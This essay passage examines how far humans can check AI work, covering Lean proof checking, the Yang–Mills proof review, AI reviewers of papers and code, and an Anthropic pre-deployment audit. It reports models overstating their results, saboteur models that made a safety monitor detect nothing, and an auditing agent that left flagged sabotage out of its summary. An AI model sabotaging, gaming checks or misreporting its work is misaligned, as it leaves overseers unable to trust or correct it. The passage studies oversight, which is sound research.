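Software can give people the same advantage with work that is much harder to follow. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The person who runs the program doesn't have to understand the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Johan Commelin led a team that verified a proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze without fully understanding it. Scholze had admitted to small lingering doubts about the proof.

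The program does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such checks, gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since no proof of a false statement should pass. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the Lean version covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved himself, the program would accept a correct proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

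In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with checked code could easily assume so. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

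Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that a model at the company Axiom translates each problem into Lean before looking for a proof, so people also need to check a statement the model wrote. Axiom later announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of an important class of mathematical objects. Its statement draws on an AI-generated library of more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that matter. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the theorem false.

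Human checking has fallen behind here, but specialists could compare 5,600 lines with the published definitions, so they mainly lack time. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the statements are faithful.

Even running the program can be difficult. The Xena author's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic, whose work was under review, had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

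### The Yang–Mills committee

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved that four-dimensional quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists in the mathematical sense. At first, only five physicists could read the proof, including a Nobel laureate and the physicist who wrote the official problem statement, according to Lausson's *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (2026).

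The five accepted the proof within a month. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the formal proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and the formal version with the informal one.

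Human reviewers found that OpenAI's formal statement was at first a little too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only n = 4 would have the same kind of fault, but noticing this one took people who knew exactly what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory". The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a problem that proof checkers do not test for.

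This is an impressive success for human checking, but it took five of the best-qualified people in the world to check one result. They also had more to read than they could finish. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that another 1,147 pages were due to follow the Lean version. On November 25, after criticism for holding material back, Douglas and colleagues released everything else OpenAI had given them, marking each item as unassessed. They still think a short, fixed delay before publication is worthwhile, because questions like these take time.

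### Experts who rejected agents' research

Most research has no proof checker, but experts have still rejected weak work by agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues report giving agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

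The reviewers could make these judgements because they had human work to compare with. If the human method had raised a score by 10 points, Sol's would have raised it by 1.5, which might look like a respectable discovery to someone who read only the write-up. Epoch AI knew that the human method had achieved much more. In the other study, the researchers had worked on the questions themselves, so they knew which choices mattered.

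These cases therefore show that experts can judge the research of near-human agents. But people had already done the research, so the cases don't show that judging it takes less work than doing it. The auditors in Auditing Sabotage Bench had two hours with an unfamiliar project and did much worse. Reviewers would be in a similar position if an agent worked on a question nobody had studied, because they would have no human result to compare with.

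A disappointing method is also easier to recognise than a wrong result that looks good. Neither study shows how often experts would accept such a result.

### An audit of models that sabotaged openly

Anthropic audits its new models before release, partly to find out whether they would sabotage the company's work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They used five variants of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two of which were harmless. An automated auditing agent ran the models through test scenarios, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and scored and summarised their behaviour. A person then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

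The person classified all five models correctly, which someone flipping a coin for each model would do one time in 32. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. The auditing agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had seen the evidence against the other two. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left this out of its overall report, and the average scores barely moved. Suppose a model has 2,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain blatant sabotage and score 10 out of 10, while the rest score 3 on average. The 10 transcripts raise the overall average only from 3 to 3.035, but sorting by score would put them at the top. The person found the saboteurs in roughly this way, by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

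The result is much less reassuring than it first sounds because the researchers had not trained the models to hide. One saboteur, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, changed it so that it detected nothing. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Recognising such behaviour takes no more ability than the model has, and probably much less. The auditor also does this job in Anthropic's real audits and knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, which is a strong reason to keep looking.

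The test was harder than a real audit in one respect. Even the harmless variants misbehaved more than the Claude model Anthropic had released, so the saboteurs stood out less. If the agent had compared the saboteurs with the released model, it would have exposed all three without help. Treutlein and colleagues suggest next testing subtler sabotage and models that hide their aims or recognise when they are being tested.

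### How accurate AI reviewers are

The auditing agent helped a person find evidence. Other AI reviewers write criticisms or give verdicts, and their accuracy varies a lot with the task.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism, judging whether each one was correct, mattered, and was backed by enough evidence. On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and each paper's top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human.

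This is a high standard for AI to meet, but the scores measure the quality of the criticisms, not the share of a paper's flaws that a reviewer found. AI reviews, which the researchers limited to five criticisms, averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. If the combined score is the share of good criticisms, and the top-rated humans wrote reviews of average length, then a GPT-5.2 review had about 2.5 good criticisms and a top-rated human's had just over four.

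About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised, so an editor can learn something new from an AI review. A panel of AI reviewers would be less useful than its size suggests, because two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans.

AI reviewers looked much weaker when they had to decide whether code was ready to merge. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests, and they worked at three effort levels, which control how much a model does before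 it answers.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches stopped | Correct patches stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 18 of 55 (33%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 30 of 55 (55%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 19 of 55 (35%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 28 of 55 (51%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 12 of 55 (22%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 27 of 55 (49%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |

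Even the best model reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The reviewers sometimes described a defect and then approved the patch anyway. In 495 reviews of wrong patches, including those at medium effort, they accepted 290, and in 111 of those they named the defect that made the patch wrong. In another 146 reviews, they named the defect and rejected the patch. So they spotted the defect in 52% of their reviews of wrong patches but acted on it in only 29%. A person who reads the comments as well as the verdict would learn of many more defects, but would also have to read the comments on sound patches.

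Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may require something the original request didn't. The test clearly checks something the request required in only six cases, and Opus at high effort stopped five of those patches. Six patches are far too few to establish a detection rate, and an AI model classified the patches afterward, with no person checking its work. Still, the true miss rate could be well below 45%. No human reviewed the same patches, so we also don't know how human reviewers would have done.

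### Whether help from AI only moves the trust

A weak AI reviewer tends to miss the same problems when asked to review again. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews at high effort, it never changed its verdict.

Zietsman (2026) found much the same in a small experiment with five short functions, each with a planted flaw that broke a rule from a particular field, such as aviation or medical record-keeping. Four AI reviewers checked each function five times without seeing the rules, and found the flaw in 57 of the 100 reviews. In 8 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and function, the reviewer missed the flaw all five times. If each review had an independent 43% chance of missing the flaw, this would happen in only about 1.5% of combinations.

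Using a model from a different company helped with one flaw. Claude missed the aviation error and stated that the wrong values were the official ones, while Gemini caught it every time. But all four reviewers missed the medical error in every run. Tests that spelled out the rules caught all five flaws, although whoever wrote them knew what the flaws were. Zietsman argues that AI review without an outside specification is circular, because the reviewer compares the code only with itself. That fits the flaws the reviewers missed, but it goes a little too far, since they caught more than half of the flaws from general knowledge.

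A person who accepts an AI reviewer's verdict without being able to judge the work is mostly trusting the reviewer instead of the model that did the work. Outside investigators had this problem when they used an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

AI assistance is a stronger answer to the capability-gap argument when the assistant produces something a person can test. In the Django study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a demonstration, such as a specific input and its result. An engineer can rerun the demonstration to see whether the problem is real. The Anthropic auditor similarly read the transcripts directly instead of relying on the agent's report. In both cases, a model did the searching and a person could do the easier job of checking what it found.

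This covers only the problems that the assistant reports. If it misses a flaw or deliberately leaves one out, the person has nothing to test. Reading a random sample of what it cleared helps a little, but a small sample could still miss rare sabotage. In one set of ordinary coding tasks, two of Anthropic's saboteur models committed blatant sabotage in under 1% of responses.

People have to trust proof checkers too, and Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. But a proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can run it again, so it is much more trustworthy than another model's opinion. However, it works only on claims that somebody has stated exactly. Few pull requests come with a complete and exact specification of what the code must do, and if the agent also writes the specification, a person still has to read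 it and decide whether it is what the team wanted.
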